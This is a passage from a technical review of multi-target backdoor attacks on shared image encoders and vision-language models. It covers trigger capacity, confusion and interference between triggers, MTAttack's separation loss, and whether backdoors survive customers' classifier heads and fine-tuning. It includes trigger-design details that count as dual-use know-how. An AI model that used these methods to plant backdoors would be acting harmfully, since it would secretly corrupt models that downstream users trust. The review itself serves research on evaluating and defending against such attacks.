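The attacker could in principle use fewer triggers than target classes. All three heads receive the same feature vector, and each assigns it one class. A trigger that always produces the same vector therefore produces one class per head, such as "stop sign", "seven" and "truck", whether or not the attacker intended all three. Covering all 43 traffic signs takes at least 43 triggers, because each trigger covers only one sign. Those same triggers could also cover the ten digits and the ten photograph classes, with repeats.

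Tasks with $K_1, K_2, \ldots, K_m$ classes have $K_1 + K_2 + \cdots + K_m$ combinations of task and class, and covering them all takes at least as many triggers as the largest $K$. An attacker who wants to choose the sign, the digit and the photograph class independently needs more triggers, one for each of the 43 × 10 × 10 = 4,300 possible outcomes.

Whether 43 triggers would be enough depends on the heads. If each head is a single linear layer, it has one list of 512 weights per class, for a total of 63 lists across the three heads. As long as no list is a weighted sum of the others, for any set of 63 scores there is a feature vector that produces it, including sets with high scores for "stop sign", "seven" and "truck" together. But the attacker doesn't know the weights, because the customers train the heads later, and the encoder may be unable to produce the required vector.

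The attacker has only reference images. If the reference vectors for the three classes are perpendicular, a vector midway between them has a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with each, compared with 1 for a trigger that matches a single reference. The vector may still fall in all three class regions, but by a smaller margin. The figure of 43 is therefore a minimum derived from counting, and no published attack on an encoder has come near it.

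The example also shows why a claim about capacity should include the number of triggers as well as targets. An attack that covers 63 combinations might use 43 triggers or 63, and the encoder would have to do different things in each case. The three-task experiment by Jia and colleagues had three triggers and three heads, which makes nine outcomes, and they report the three intended ones.

### Room in the feature space

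A feature vector of 512 numbers has room for far more than 512 directions that a backdoor can use, because the target vectors only need to be far enough apart for a head to distinguish them. At most 512 would fit if they all had to be perpendicular to one another.

Take two random directions in 512 dimensions. Their cosine similarity is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044. A similarity of 0.3 is nearly seven standard deviations from the average, and the chance that a given pair exceeds it is about two in a trillion. Among 100,000 random directions there are about five billion pairs, so the expected number of pairs above 0.3 is

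$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 99{,}999}{2} \times 2 \times 10^{-12} \approx 0.01$$

About 99 times out of 100, every two of the 100,000 directions will be more than 72 degrees apart. If an attacker could map each trigger to any direction, the number of dimensions in the feature vector would hardly limit the number of triggers.

Real encoders can't use every direction in the space. The last step of a standard ResNet-18 averages numbers that cannot be negative, so its feature vectors occupy only a small part of the space. Removing the minus signs from random directions raises the typical similarity between two of them from zero to about 0.64. This doesn't imply a low limit, because the network can still produce vectors that are far apart, for instance by setting most of the numbers close to zero. But the figure of 100,000 applies to the whole space, so it isn't an estimate of how many targets the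 encoder can carry.

An arbitrary direction is also of no use to the attacker, because a trigger has to produce a vector that a head trained on clean images will assign to the intended class, and the positions of those classes depend on the clean encoder. The calculation rules out a shortage of dimensions as an obstacle, but it doesn't show whether an encoder can learn to recognise many triggers and map each one to a vector for its intended class.

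### A thousand targets in one classifier

Ordinary classifiers provide better evidence that a network can learn many triggers. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, gave each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own trigger. Their attacker adds triggers to a small part of a labelled training set and changes the label of each altered image to the corresponding target. The victim then trains a ResNet-18 on that dataset from scratch.

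Schneider and colleagues derive each class's trigger from its image features, so classes with similar features get similar triggers. They take 25 images of each class, compute their feature vectors with a publicly available network, and compress these to the 30 numbers that best separate the classes. For each number, a class gets a 1 if its average is above the average of all classes and a 0 otherwise. The resulting 30-bit code becomes a grid of black and white squares in the corner of the image, covering 3.8% of it. For comparison, the researchers also give each class a grid of random colours. In a further version, they blend the grid faintly over the whole image.

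| Poisoned images | Per class | Feature-based patches | Random patches | Feature-based blends | Random blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (0.16%) | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 (0.39%) | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 8 | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

These figures are averages over all 1,000 classes, so an average of 80% doesn't mean that all 1,000 backdoors work. If the triggers had no effect, the average would be 0.1%, because each image gets one label out of 1,000. The attack with only two poisoned images per class is therefore very effective on average, but its success rate was 98% for the median class and 0% for the worst. Even with 5,000 poisoned images, at least one class remained at 0%.

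The random patches are a better test of capacity. With eight poisoned images per class, the network learned 1,000 unrelated patterns and produced the right target every time. Its accuracy was 69.43%, compared with 68.49% for the clean ResNet-18, so the backdoors did not visibly reduce it. With five images per class, the same patterns had almost no effect. The network could evidently hold all 1,000 triggers, so whether the attack worked here depended on the amount of poisoned data.

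In Schneider and colleagues' larger tests, which used 12,000 poisoned images and larger networks, the feature-based attack succeeded 99.73% of the time on 2,000 classes, 91.75% on 4,000 and 47.31% on 6,000. The drop may reflect limited network capacity, but the number of poisoned images per class also fell from six to three to two and the total dataset grew, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

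Adding targets can also help the attacker. In one test, Schneider and colleagues poisoned a single image in each of 100 classes, which alone had negligible success. As they poisoned more images in the other 900 classes, success on the original 100 rose to over 70%. Similar classes share parts of their triggers, so learning one trigger helps the network learn another. Random triggers showed no such effect. How the success rate changes as targets are added therefore depends on how the attacker designs the triggers, and it needn't fall steadily.

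Part of this carries over to a shared encoder. The last layer of a ResNet-18 is linear and receives 512 numbers, so the rest of the network must have turned the 1,000 patterns into vectors that a linear layer could separate. Jia and colleagues attacked the same type of network body, though their images were smaller. The architecture is therefore unlikely to limit an encoder to three or five targets.

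The main difference is that the universal attack trains the last layer on triggered images with the attacker's labels, so that layer can adapt to wherever the network maps them. A customer of a shared encoder trains the last layer on clean images, so the encoder itself has to map triggered images close to those of the target class. One could test the effect of this difference by replacing the last layer of a universally backdoored classifier with one trained on clean data, but Schneider and colleagues didn't do so.

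They did fine-tune the whole classifier on about 12,800 clean images, and the attack's success rate with two poisoned images per class fell only from 80.1% to 70.3%. But that fine-tuning started from the poisoned last layer. They say their work covers training from scratch, and that attacks on pretrained models such as CLIP need more research. Their result also covers only one task, so it doesn't show what would happen with several heads that have different classes.

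### What could limit an encoder sooner

Similarity between classes is probably one limit on how many targets an encoder can carry. A 30-bit code has more than a billion possible values, so if 1,000 classes had random codes, the chance that any two matched would be about 1 in 2,000. But Schneider and colleagues found that 30 bits didn't distinguish all their classes, and they blame this for the attack's failure to reach 100%. Their codes are based on the features of real images, and some classes have similar features.

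There were probably few duplicate codes. Classes with the same code have the same trigger, so their success rates can't add up to more than 100%. An average of 95.7% over 1,000 classes therefore requires at least 957 different codes. But someone attacking an encoder may face a harder version of the problem, because the triggered vectors have to lie near real examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that small distances between classes explain their weakest single-target result with optimised triggers, 91.47% on Caltech 256 with a VGG-11 network.

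The triggers may also be hard for the network to tell apart. With 8,000 poisoned images and the same type of network, the random patches in the table above succeeded every time, while the random blends succeeded no more often than chance. The network had room for 1,000 targets in both cases, so the difference must come from how easily it learned the patterns. A capacity measured with one type of trigger is therefore a poor guide to the capacity with another.

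Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, showed that faint triggers can work for 1,000 classes if the attacker optimises them. A second network generates all the triggers together and passes information between similar classes, so that related targets get related patterns. The attacker trains it to keep the changes faint while making an existing ResNet-18 predict the desired class. Then, as in the earlier attack, the attacker adds the triggers to a small part of a labelled dataset and changes the labels. The results depend strongly on the network that the victim trains:

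| Poisoned images per class | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.0% | 79.35% | 5.10% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 90.66% | 57.72% |
| 8 | 93.8% | 93.75% | 75.37% |

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues report success of up to 91.3% at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, but their detailed results for that rate, two images per class, are 72.0% and 79.35% on the ResNets. They compare their attack with the blended version of the universal attack, which scored 0.4% at the same rate. The visible patches had scored 80.1%. The newer attack therefore improves concealment but doesn't raise the number of targets.

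Because 1,000 faint patterns can cover the same pixels and remain distinguishable, it is more plausible that whole-image triggers for encoders, like those of Wang and colleagues, could extend beyond five targets. This isn't certain, because the figures were low for the vision transformer, a type of network that many current encoders use. However, Lin and colleagues optimised the triggers on a ResNet, whereas an encoder attacker has the actual network and wouldn't have to rely on triggers transferring from a different one.

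The attacker optimises the triggers to fool a clean ResNet-18, so some may also work on another ResNet-18 that nobody has poisoned. The encoder doesn't need to store a backdoor to the extent that a trigger already works without one. The main results don't include success rates on a clean network, so readers can't tell from them how much the poisoned training contributed.

The need to preserve clean accuracy may also limit how many targets an encoder can carry. The encoder has to respond strongly to every trigger and still treat ordinary images as before. The more patterns it responds to, the more likely an ordinary image is to contain something similar. As a made-up example, suppose each trigger is set off by accident on 1 in 10,000 clean images, independently of the others. Five triggers would disturb 0.05% of images, too few for an accuracy test of the usual size to detect, while a thousand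 would disturb about 9.5%.

Schneider and colleagues' thousand patches had no such effect, so evidently a detailed grid rarely appears by accident. A plain white or green square might appear more often. Labelled training also corrects accidental triggering directly, because an ordinary image that sets off a trigger gets the wrong class and raises the loss. BadEncoder's clean-image term does something similar for the shadow images, but a customer's images may contain patterns that the shadow images lacked. Good accuracy with three or five targets doesn't show whether accuracy would stay good with hundreds.

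### Attackers who also influence the classifier

In other multi-target attacks, the attacker has more control over the finished classifier than a supplier of encoders does. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack with N target classes and M triggers for each, any one of which is enough to produce that class. Each trigger is a clean image of its target class, which a trained network hides inside other images. The attacker then poisons a labelled dataset, and Hou and colleagues report that altering 2% of it can be enough.

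An attack with four targets and three triggers for each has twelve triggers but controls only four classes. If a defender blocks one trigger, the other two for that target still work. Likewise, someone who finds three triggers in an encoder hasn't necessarily found three targets.

Hou and colleagues' method hides triggers only in images from non-target classes, which limits how many targets it can have. In a ten-class task with nine targets, all the poisoned images would come from the one remaining class, and with ten targets there would be no images to poison. An encoder attack avoids this limit because its shadow images have no labels, which lets the attacker add any trigger to any of them. However, Hou and colleagues' attacker can attach the target label directly to each poisoned image.

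An attacker who controls both an encoder and the model that uses its vectors can train that model to respond to an unusual vector. Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) did this with text-to-image models in *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models*. They planted one part of a backdoor in the text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors, and the other in the model that generates an image from them. When the prompt contains the trigger, the encoder replaces the first of its vectors with one in which every number is 2. The attacker trains the image model to produce a chosen picture or style when it receives this vector.

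An attacker who supplies both parts of a text-to-image model can train the second part to recognise a vector that doesn't resemble any normal input. Such an attacker could make much better use of a high-dimensional space by choosing an easily distinguished code for each target. A supplier of image encoders can also make the encoder produce unusual vectors, but the customer's head was never trained to interpret them. Jiang and colleagues designed their text-to-image backdoor to stay inactive when a user combines either part with a clean counterpart. Success in a complete text-to-image model is therefore poor evidence of how many targets would work in an encoder whose heads come from other people.

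*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proposes memorization capacity as a formal measure of the spare capacity a backdoor needs. It is roughly the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which a classifier from a given family could assign any labels while still classifying ordinary data correctly. If the number is zero, a backdoor would have to change the classifier's behaviour on ordinary data.

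Suppose a linear classifier with two classes takes inputs of 512 numbers, but ordinary inputs vary in only 500 independent directions. The weights along the other 12 directions don't affect how ordinary inputs are labeled, so an attacker who chooses the weights can use each of these directions to decide the label of a different group of triggered inputs.

An attacker who supplies only the shared encoder can't set the head's weights in the 12 unused directions. If a customer trains a linear head on clean images by ordinary gradient descent, those weights keep their starting values, because clean images produce no gradient in those directions. A trigger that pushes the feature vector in one of them will produce whatever class the random starting weights favour, or have no effect if the weights started at zero. To produce a chosen class reliably, the attacker has to use directions that the clean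 images also use. The encoder's own weights probably have a large capacity, but estimating it from memorization capacity would require a precise description of the network and the data.

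## Measuring how the targets interfere with one another

A trigger's success rate measures only how often it works in its own task. It doesn't show how the trigger affects the other classifiers on the backbone, or which classes images receive when the attack fails. Two encoders with the same success rates can therefore behave very differently, and distinguishing them requires more measurements.

### Every trigger on every task

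The full measurement is a table with a row for each trigger and a column for each task. To fill in a cell, a tester adds the row's trigger to every test image of the column's task, passes the images through the encoder and that task's head, and records the share of images that receive each class. An extra row with no trigger shows how the classifiers normally behave. The tester can then calculate the confusion rate, which is how often one trigger produces another's target.

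BadEncoder reports only three of the nine cells for its three-task experiment, one for each trigger on its own task. Confusion could only have appeared in the other six. GTSRB had a single target, so its classifier could label an image carrying the GTSRB trigger as "priority sign" or as some sign the attacker hadn't chosen, but none of its classes was another trigger's target. Filling in the missing cells would have taken only two more passes over the 46,632 test images in the three datasets.

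Their experiment with three STL10 classes is more informative because all three triggers act on one classifier. The classifier gives each image one class, so a trigger's success and confusion rates can't add up to more than 100%. The airplane trigger succeeded 99.73% of the time, so its confusion rate was at most 0.27%. The limit is 0.14% for the horse trigger and zero for the truck trigger. These results rule out serious confusion between the three triggers, which are squares of different colours in different places.

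The baseline matters again at lower success rates. In a ten-class task with equal class sizes and three targets, a trigger with no effect would score about 10% for success and 20% for confusion, because three tenths of the images already belong to a target class. A tester can compare the figures with the no-trigger row or leave out images whose true class is a target.

A hypothetical encoder has three backdoors. The sign trigger should produce "stop sign" in a traffic-sign task, the digit trigger "seven" in a digit task, and the photo trigger "truck" in a photograph task. Each cell below shows the share of images classified as that column's target class.

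| Trigger (invented data) | Traffic signs: "stop sign" | Digits: "seven" | Photographs: "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign trigger | 97% | 9% | 12% |
| Digit trigger | 3% | 98% | 11% |
| Photo trigger | 91% | 10% | 99% |
| No trigger | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The average success rate on the diagonal is 98%, but the photo trigger also makes the traffic-sign classifier label 91% of traffic signs as stop signs. A paper that reported only the diagonal would omit this interference, and blocking the sign trigger alone would not make the classifier safe. The six off-diagonal cells have an average confusion rate of 22.7%, but one cell is very high and the other five are close to normal. Papers should therefore report the worst cell along with the average.

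These numbers leave out most of each distribution. With the sign trigger present, the photograph classifier labels 12% of photographs "truck", close to the usual 10%. Suppose it labels 71% of the same photographs "ship". This would not count as confusion, because "ship" is not one of the targets, but the classifier would still misclassify most photographs that contain the sign trigger.

To find out why the photo trigger affects traffic signs, which the table also doesn't show, the tester needs a second encoder that contains only the photo trigger. If the trigger still turns 91% of signs into stop signs, the other backdoors aren't the cause, and the vector for "truck" lies in the traffic-sign head's region for "stop sign". If it turns only 2% of them into stop signs, training the three backdoors together caused the confusion.

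### How interference arises

The most obvious cause of interference is triggers with similar features. If the encoder gives two triggers nearly the same vector, downstream classifiers will mostly assign them the same classes. Hou and colleagues compared their attack, which hides a different photograph for each target, with an older attack called One-to-N, which makes different pixel changes inside the same small square. With four targets, One-to-N succeeded 87.35% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 76.34% on GTSRB, compared with 99.70% and 99.89% for their attack. They had to write their own version of One-to-N because its code wasn't available, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They also report only success rates, so some of the failures may have been images that kept their correct class rather than images assigned to another trigger's target.

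Two targets can also be too similar, such as two speed limits. This should cause confusion only between similar pairs. A tester who has the reference images can check whether the confused pairs are the ones with the highest cosine similarity.

Pairs of targets can also compete for the same weights, and then a trigger may fail without producing another trigger's target. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in audio in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*. Their network identifies which of 5,994 people is speaking, and each trigger is a different clicking sound, such as the click of a pen or a computer mouse.

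| Targets | Average success | Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.49% | not applicable |
| 5 | 83.72% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 72.29% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 75.40% | 0.17% |
| 50 | 65.98% | 0.29% |

With 50 targets, about a third of the attempts failed, but almost none of the failures produced another trigger's target, so the network could evidently distinguish the clicks. Fortier and colleagues poisoned recordings from 100 speakers per trigger in that test and from 250 in the others, which is a simpler explanation for part of the last drop. It can't explain the drop from one target to five. The numbering of the triggers suggests that the click from the single-target test was among the five. If so, it lost at least seven points, because the best of the five reached 90.34%. These networks learned from poisoned labels, so the size of the effect may be different in an image encoder.

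Targets may also interfere when one image contains two triggers. BadEncoder's objective never includes such an image, so nothing in the training determines which target it receives, if any. A thorough test of three triggers would need four more rows in the table, three for the pairs and one for all three. If someone downloads an encoder that already has a backdoor and retrains it to add another, the retraining can weaken or erase the first.

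### Coexistence, overwriting and cross-activation

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* examines several of these effects in ordinary classifiers. The researchers took ten triggers from earlier attacks, including a single altered pixel (OnePixel), a checkerboard patch (BadNets) and patterns that a network computes for each image (Dynamic). They added each trigger to a different 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained classifiers on the result.

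When all ten triggers had the same target, they coexisted with almost no loss in performance. On a ResNet-18, the average success rate was 97.95%, compared with 97.96% when each trigger had its own classifier. Average clean accuracy was 92.88%, compared with 93.11%. However, a shared target makes confusion between triggers impossible to detect, because every trigger is supposed to produce the same class. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026), a later paper on defences, also uses one target for all the triggers, so its results can't measure confusion either.

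In another version, the researchers chose targets at random. Their formula draws a new label for every image, but several triggers succeeded nearly 100% of the time, which is possible only if each trigger kept one target. The average over four networks fell to 86.40%, and two triggers account for most of the fall:

| Trigger | Shared target | Random targets |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 51.61% |
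| Adv | 99.75% | 41.76% |
| Average of the other eight | 98.12% | 96.33% |

Adv is the BadNets checkerboard with a small perturbation added. If a network detects the checkerboard but can't distinguish the two versions, and they have different targets, their success rates should add up to a little under 100%. The sum averages 93.37% and is between 90.74% and 95.81% on each of the four networks. This looks very much like confusion between two similar triggers, but that is an inference because the paper doesn't report which classes the failed images received. It says only that other triggers may easily influence fixed patterns.

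Overwriting appeared when the researchers added the triggers one after another, ten epochs of training apart. OnePixel succeeded 91.85% of the time at first, 40.95% after they added BadNets and 2.48% after they added Trojan, a patch designed by optimisation. Most of the other early triggers also weakened. An attacker who controls the encoder can avoid this by training all the triggers together, as Jia and colleagues did. A backdoor is at greater risk of being overwritten in an encoder that other people download, modify and republish. Overwriting is unreliable protection, though, because the retraining that erased OnePixel also added a new backdoor.

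The paper's evidence for cross-activation, in which one trigger activates another's backdoor, is harder to interpret. It reports that Trojan, Blend and Dynamic each activated the BadNets backdoor 100% of the time, and that Trojan and Dynamic activated each other's at 93.66% and 79.18%. This could mean that a network trained on the BadNets checkerboard also responded to patterns it had never encountered. But the paper also reports that the BadNets success rate rose from 45% back to 100% when the researchers added Dynamic, which would mean that training on a later trigger revived an earlier one. The paper's explanation, that the patterns have similar pixels, could account for either effect. The difference matters when testing an encoder because only the first effect would let an attacker use a trigger that nobody implanted.

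The same study also combined four triggers with the same target in one image and trained on the combination. Each new trigger made up a quarter of the image and the previous version made up the rest, so the last trigger had a final weight of 25%, the first about 11% and the original photograph about 32%. The combination succeeded at least 90% of the time. Two of its parts were less effective alone: an image filter called Nash succeeded 52.86% of the time and the warping from WaNet 21.37%. Changing the order also changed how well the parts worked alone, and triggers applied early tended to work less well than later ones. Since all four had the same target, the experiment doesn't show which trigger would determine the result if their targets differed. Jia and colleagues' squares don't overlap, so the order of adding them wouldn't matter.

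### Confusion measured directly

*MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measured confusion in large vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model and describe pictures. Each target in the main experiment is a caption about a public figure. An attempt succeeds if the output contains the trigger's own target and counts as confusion if it contains another trigger's target.

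They compared their attack with five earlier ones that they adapted to several targets. ReFool adds a faint reflection to the image, using a different group of reflections for each target. VL-Trojan optimises a pattern that moves the encoder's output away from that of clean images, and produces several triggers by starting from different random noise each time. The results below are for captioned photographs from the Flickr-30K dataset, with success first and confusion second.

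| Model | Attack | One target (success only) | Two targets | Four targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | ReFool | 89.20% | 53.00% / 42.65% | 24.78% / 61.48% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | VL-Trojan | 94.40% | 92.50% / 5.45% | 75.83% / 22.50% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | MTAttack | 98.10% | 98.00% / 0.30% | 99.03% / 0.20% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ReFool | 97.90% | 67.95% / 29.00% | 48.23% / 50.25% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VL-Trojan | 99.90% | 94.80% / 5.05% | 92.18% / 7.73% |
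| LLaVA-1.5 | MTAttack | 99.90% | 98.45% / 1.55% | 98.13% / 1.85% |

For ReFool with four targets on MiniGPT-v2, the two rates add up to 86.26%, which is the share of outputs that contained one of the attacker's targets. The model therefore usually detected that there was a trigger, but it chose the right target in only 29% of those cases, compared with 25% for guessing. This problem wasn't visible in the test with one target, where ReFool's success rate was 89.20%. A shortage of poisoned examples can't be the reason, because each trigger had 800 poisoned images in the tests with several targets and only 400 in the test with one.

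The confusion rate also varies a lot between settings. VL-Trojan's rate with four targets on MiniGPT-v2 fell from 22.50% to 1.83% on COCO, another set of captioned photographs. VL-Trojan has no mechanism for keeping its triggers distinct, so whether they end up that way may depend partly on the random starting noise. The gap between VL-Trojan and MTAttack in any one row is therefore a rough guide at best. MTAttack's advantage is more convincing because it recurs across three models and both datasets. On the third model, Qwen2.5-VL, with four targets on Flickr-30K, MTAttack had a confusion rate of 4.25%, compared with 46.20% for VL-Trojan.

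Wang, Pang and colleagues also tested eight targets on LLaVA-1.5. MTAttack's success rate was 96.83% on Flickr-30K and 97.85% on COCO, with confusion at 3.16% and 2.11%. With four targets, confusion was 1.85% and 0.58%, so it seems to grow slowly with the number of targets. An attack that blends different Hello Kitty pictures into images had 7.10% confusion with eight targets on Flickr-30K, about the same as its 7.43% with four.

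Fainter triggers were easier to confuse. On Qwen2.5-VL with four targets, MTAttack's confusion rose from 4.25% to 7.43% when the largest allowed pixel change fell from 24 to 16 (on a scale from 0 to 255).

Tests of a defence should measure confusion as well as success. When the researchers randomly cropped the images, including those used for training, VL-Trojan's success on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 92.18% to 32.70%, but confusion rose from 7.73% to 66.93%. More than 99% of the outputs therefore still contained one of the attacker's targets, although cropping would appear to have removed most of the backdoor if only success were measured.

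### How MTAttack separates its triggers

MTAttack optimises all its triggers together and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Each of the $N$ triggers has a prototype, a learned vector that represents the group of images containing that trigger, and prototype 0 represents clean images. With $s(i,k)$ as the cosine similarity between the encoder's vector for an image $x$ with trigger $i$ and prototype $k$, the separation loss is

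$$L_{\text{sep}} = \operatorname{mean}_x \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,s(i,k) - s(i,i)}\Big)$$

where the mean is over the images and $k$ runs over every prototype from 0 to $N$ except $i$. Apart from the way it is written here, the loss has almost the same form as SimCLR's. The loss falls when images with trigger $i$ move towards their own prototype and away from all the others, including the one for clean images.

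Suppose there are two triggers and every image matches its prototype. If the two triggered groups and the clean group point in directions 120 degrees apart, the loss is 0.74. If both triggers instead produce the same vector, directly opposite the clean images, the loss roughly doubles to 1.52. BadEncoder's objective has no term that penalizes indistinguishable triggers.

A second, lightly weighted term penalises the squared distance between each triggered image's vector and its prototype, which makes the groups compact. The researchers tested the two terms separately with four targets on LLaVA-1.5 and COCO. Confusion was 1.23% with the separation term alone, 1.50% with the compactness term alone and 0.58% with both, compared with 7.43% for VL-Trojan. The compactness term did nearly as well as the separation term, which is surprising because nothing in it pushes triggers apart. Some of the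 improvement over VL-Trojan may come from giving each trigger a consistent effect on every image, and explicit separation may contribute less than the design suggests.

This evidence is limited mainly by where the attack takes place. In MTAttack, the attacker uses the image encoder only to design the triggers, then adds poisoned examples to the data on which the developer fine-tunes the whole system to follow instructions. The language model learns from these examples which caption belongs to each trigger, so the groups of triggered images can lie anywhere in the encoder's feature space as long as they are distinct. An attacker who backdoors a shared encoder, however, has to place each group near real images of its target class.

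In another respect, the results may exaggerate the problem for encoders. ReFool's triggers were confused largely because training never made their vectors distinct enough. BadEncoder retrains the encoder and can teach it to distinguish patterns that the clean encoder treats alike. The confusion rates from *MTAttack* are therefore good evidence that single-target success doesn't predict multi-target success, but they aren't estimates of the rates for BadEncoder or TransTroj.

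### Is the lower GTSRB result interference?

In BadEncoder, the success rate for GTSRB's priority sign fell from 98.64% with one backdoor to 93.35% when the encoder also contained backdoors for SVHN and STL10. This is the clearest sign of possible interference in a multi-target attack on an encoder pretrained without labels. GTSRB had only one target, so confusion between targets can't explain the drop. The other two backdoors may have weakened this one, or the difference may be due to chance.

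The comparison is cleaner than for the other two tasks because GTSRB kept the same white square in the same corner. The drop of 5.29 percentage points is also too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images, since with 12,600 images the standard error of the difference is about a quarter of a point.

Chance in training is harder to exclude, because encoders trained with different random seeds will differ somewhat and Jia and colleagues give only one figure per setting. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how large these differences can be. They planted a single backdoor in a pretrained encoder, fine-tuned the whole model on clean data and repeated this with five seeds. With a ResNet-50, the backdoor's average success rate was 91.94% ± 7.24 on images of tissue and 94.11% ± 1.20 on aerial photographs (95% confidence intervals).

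If Jin and colleagues calculated the intervals in the usual way for five runs, individual runs had a standard deviation of about 5.8 points on the tissue images and 1.0 on the aerial photographs. Two single runs would then typically differ by around 8 points on the tissue images and 1.4 on the aerial photographs, so a drop of 5.29 points would be unremarkable on the tissue images but very unlikely on the aerial photographs. Neither figure can be applied directly to BadEncoder, because their attack is different and includes fine-tuning, which probably adds variation.

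Jia and colleagues' own results suggest less variation. They trained two more encoders with only the GTSRB backdoor, using 10,000 shadow images similar or identical to the pretraining images, with success rates of 98.19% and 97.52%. The shadow images had changed, so these weren't exact repeats, but all three single-target results were within about one percentage point of one another. The success rate fell to 93.27%, about as low as with three targets, only when they used photographs of food as shadow images.

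Results from other systems show no consistent pattern. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that triggers in language models stayed within 2% of their single-trigger success rates, and attributes the differences to natural variation. When Hou and colleagues attacked one, two, four and five classes of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the success rates were 99.97%, 96.75%, 93.62% and 99.72%. Success fell by about six points between one and four targets but almost fully recovered with five, so interference did not grow steadily with the number of targets.

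The GTSRB drop is probably more than random variation, though one run can't establish that. Even if the drop is real, the triggers may not have competed with one another. BadEncoder's default settings cut each pair's weight to a third when there are three pairs, and this reduction alone could weaken the backdoor with the smallest margin.

A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could train five encoders with one target and five with three, each with a different seed. A five-point drop would be clear if success varies by about one point between runs of the same setup, but ten encoders would be too few to tell if it varies by nearly six. Researchers could also train single-target encoders with the clean-image term weighted three times as heavily, which would reproduce the balance of the three-target objective without the other two triggers. If success also fell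 to about 93% in these encoders, the weighting would be enough to explain the drop.

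## Which targets survive in each downstream classifier

Even if no other trigger interferes with a backdoor, it can still fail in a particular customer's system. It works only if the customer's task includes the target class and the classifier head assigns the reference image to that class. Its success also depends on whether the customer froze or fine-tuned the encoder, and on which of the encoder's outputs the system uses. The same backdoor can therefore work for some customers and not for others, and the attacker normally can't observe any of these conditions.

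### The target class and the reference image

A trigger can only produce a class that the classifier has. A "leopard" trigger can succeed on CIFAR-100 but not in a digit classifier. It will still change the feature vector that the digit classifier receives, and may well change the predicted digit. Jia and colleagues tested classifiers for tasks they hadn't targeted, but only on clean images, so their results don't show what a trigger does in such a task.

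A target can survive in a downstream classifier that has no class with exactly the same name. The 37 classes in Oxford-IIIT Pet are cat and dog breeds, and none is called "dog", but a trigger for "dog" would probably produce one of the dog breeds. Someone who compares only class names could therefore miss a working backdoor.

If the class is present, the head also has to recognise the reference image. Jia and colleagues tested three truck photographs. The attack succeeded 99.73% of the time with Truck 0, which the head recognised, but 11.64% of the time with Truck 1 and 0.23% with Truck 2, both of which it misclassified. Backdoored accuracy was between 75.33% and 76.18% whichever photographs they used, so it could not be used to tell which ones had worked.

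The 0.23% for Truck 2 shows that the trigger worked but led to the wrong class. A tenth of the test images show trucks, and the classifier would have labelled most of those "truck" if the trigger had done nothing. It used that label for only about 18 of 8,000 images, so the trigger must have moved nearly every truck photograph into some other class. The 11.64% for Truck 1 is harder to interpret because it is close to the baseline of 10.38% and could come from a weak trigger or from vectors near the edge of the truck region.

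Using all three photographs still gave 99.24%, although the head misclassified two of them. With several references, the matching term pulls triggered images towards a vector between them, and a linear head's score for the average of several vectors is the average of its scores for each. If the head favours "truck" over "ship" by 0.6 points for one photograph and "ship" over "truck" by 0.1 and 0.2 for the others, the average favours "truck" by 0.1. If the other two each favoured "ship" by 0.4, the average would favour "ship" by about 0.07 and the attack would miss its target.

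Jia and colleagues conclude that one correctly classified reference image is enough for a target to survive. They tested this on only one set of photographs. The example suggests that it won't always hold, although their classifier heads had hidden layers and wouldn't average scores as exactly as the head in the example.

In their other experiments, they assume that the downstream classifier recognises the reference image. The success rates near 99% therefore apply to that case, and an attacker with only one reference image and no access to the classifier is less likely to succeed. Two customers with identical classes can also get different results if they train their classifiers on different images.

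A classifier can be inaccurate overall and still meet the condition. Zero-shot CLIP classified only 29.83% of traffic signs correctly, but the "stop sign" trigger succeeded 99.82% of the time.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

Training a head on a frozen encoder can change which class a trigger's vector falls in, but not the vector itself. When Jia and colleagues trained heads on a backdoored CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded 99.33% of the time on GTSRB, 99.81% on STL10 and 99.99% on SVHN.

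Fine-tuning can change the vector itself, and customers have good reason to fine-tune because it can improve accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, clean CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 61.87% as a zero-shot classifier, 78.48% with a trained head and 83.88% after fine-tuning.

The TransTroj paper compares its attack on six tasks with BadEncoder and with NeuBA, which uses preset vectors. The whole model was fine-tuned for 20 epochs each time, and the table gives the attack success rates afterward.

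| Attack and encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 | Oxford-IIIT Pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 9.81% | 1.12% | 5.75% | 1.04% | 26.87% | 81.28% |
| BadEncoder, VGG-11 | 9.64% | 3.81% | 5.71% | 58.99% | 33.59% | 75.14% |
| BadEncoder, ViT-B/16 | 0.09% | 0.41% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| NeuBA, ResNet-18 | 13.74% | 4.62% | 7.71% | 9.85% | 2.92% | 4.47% |
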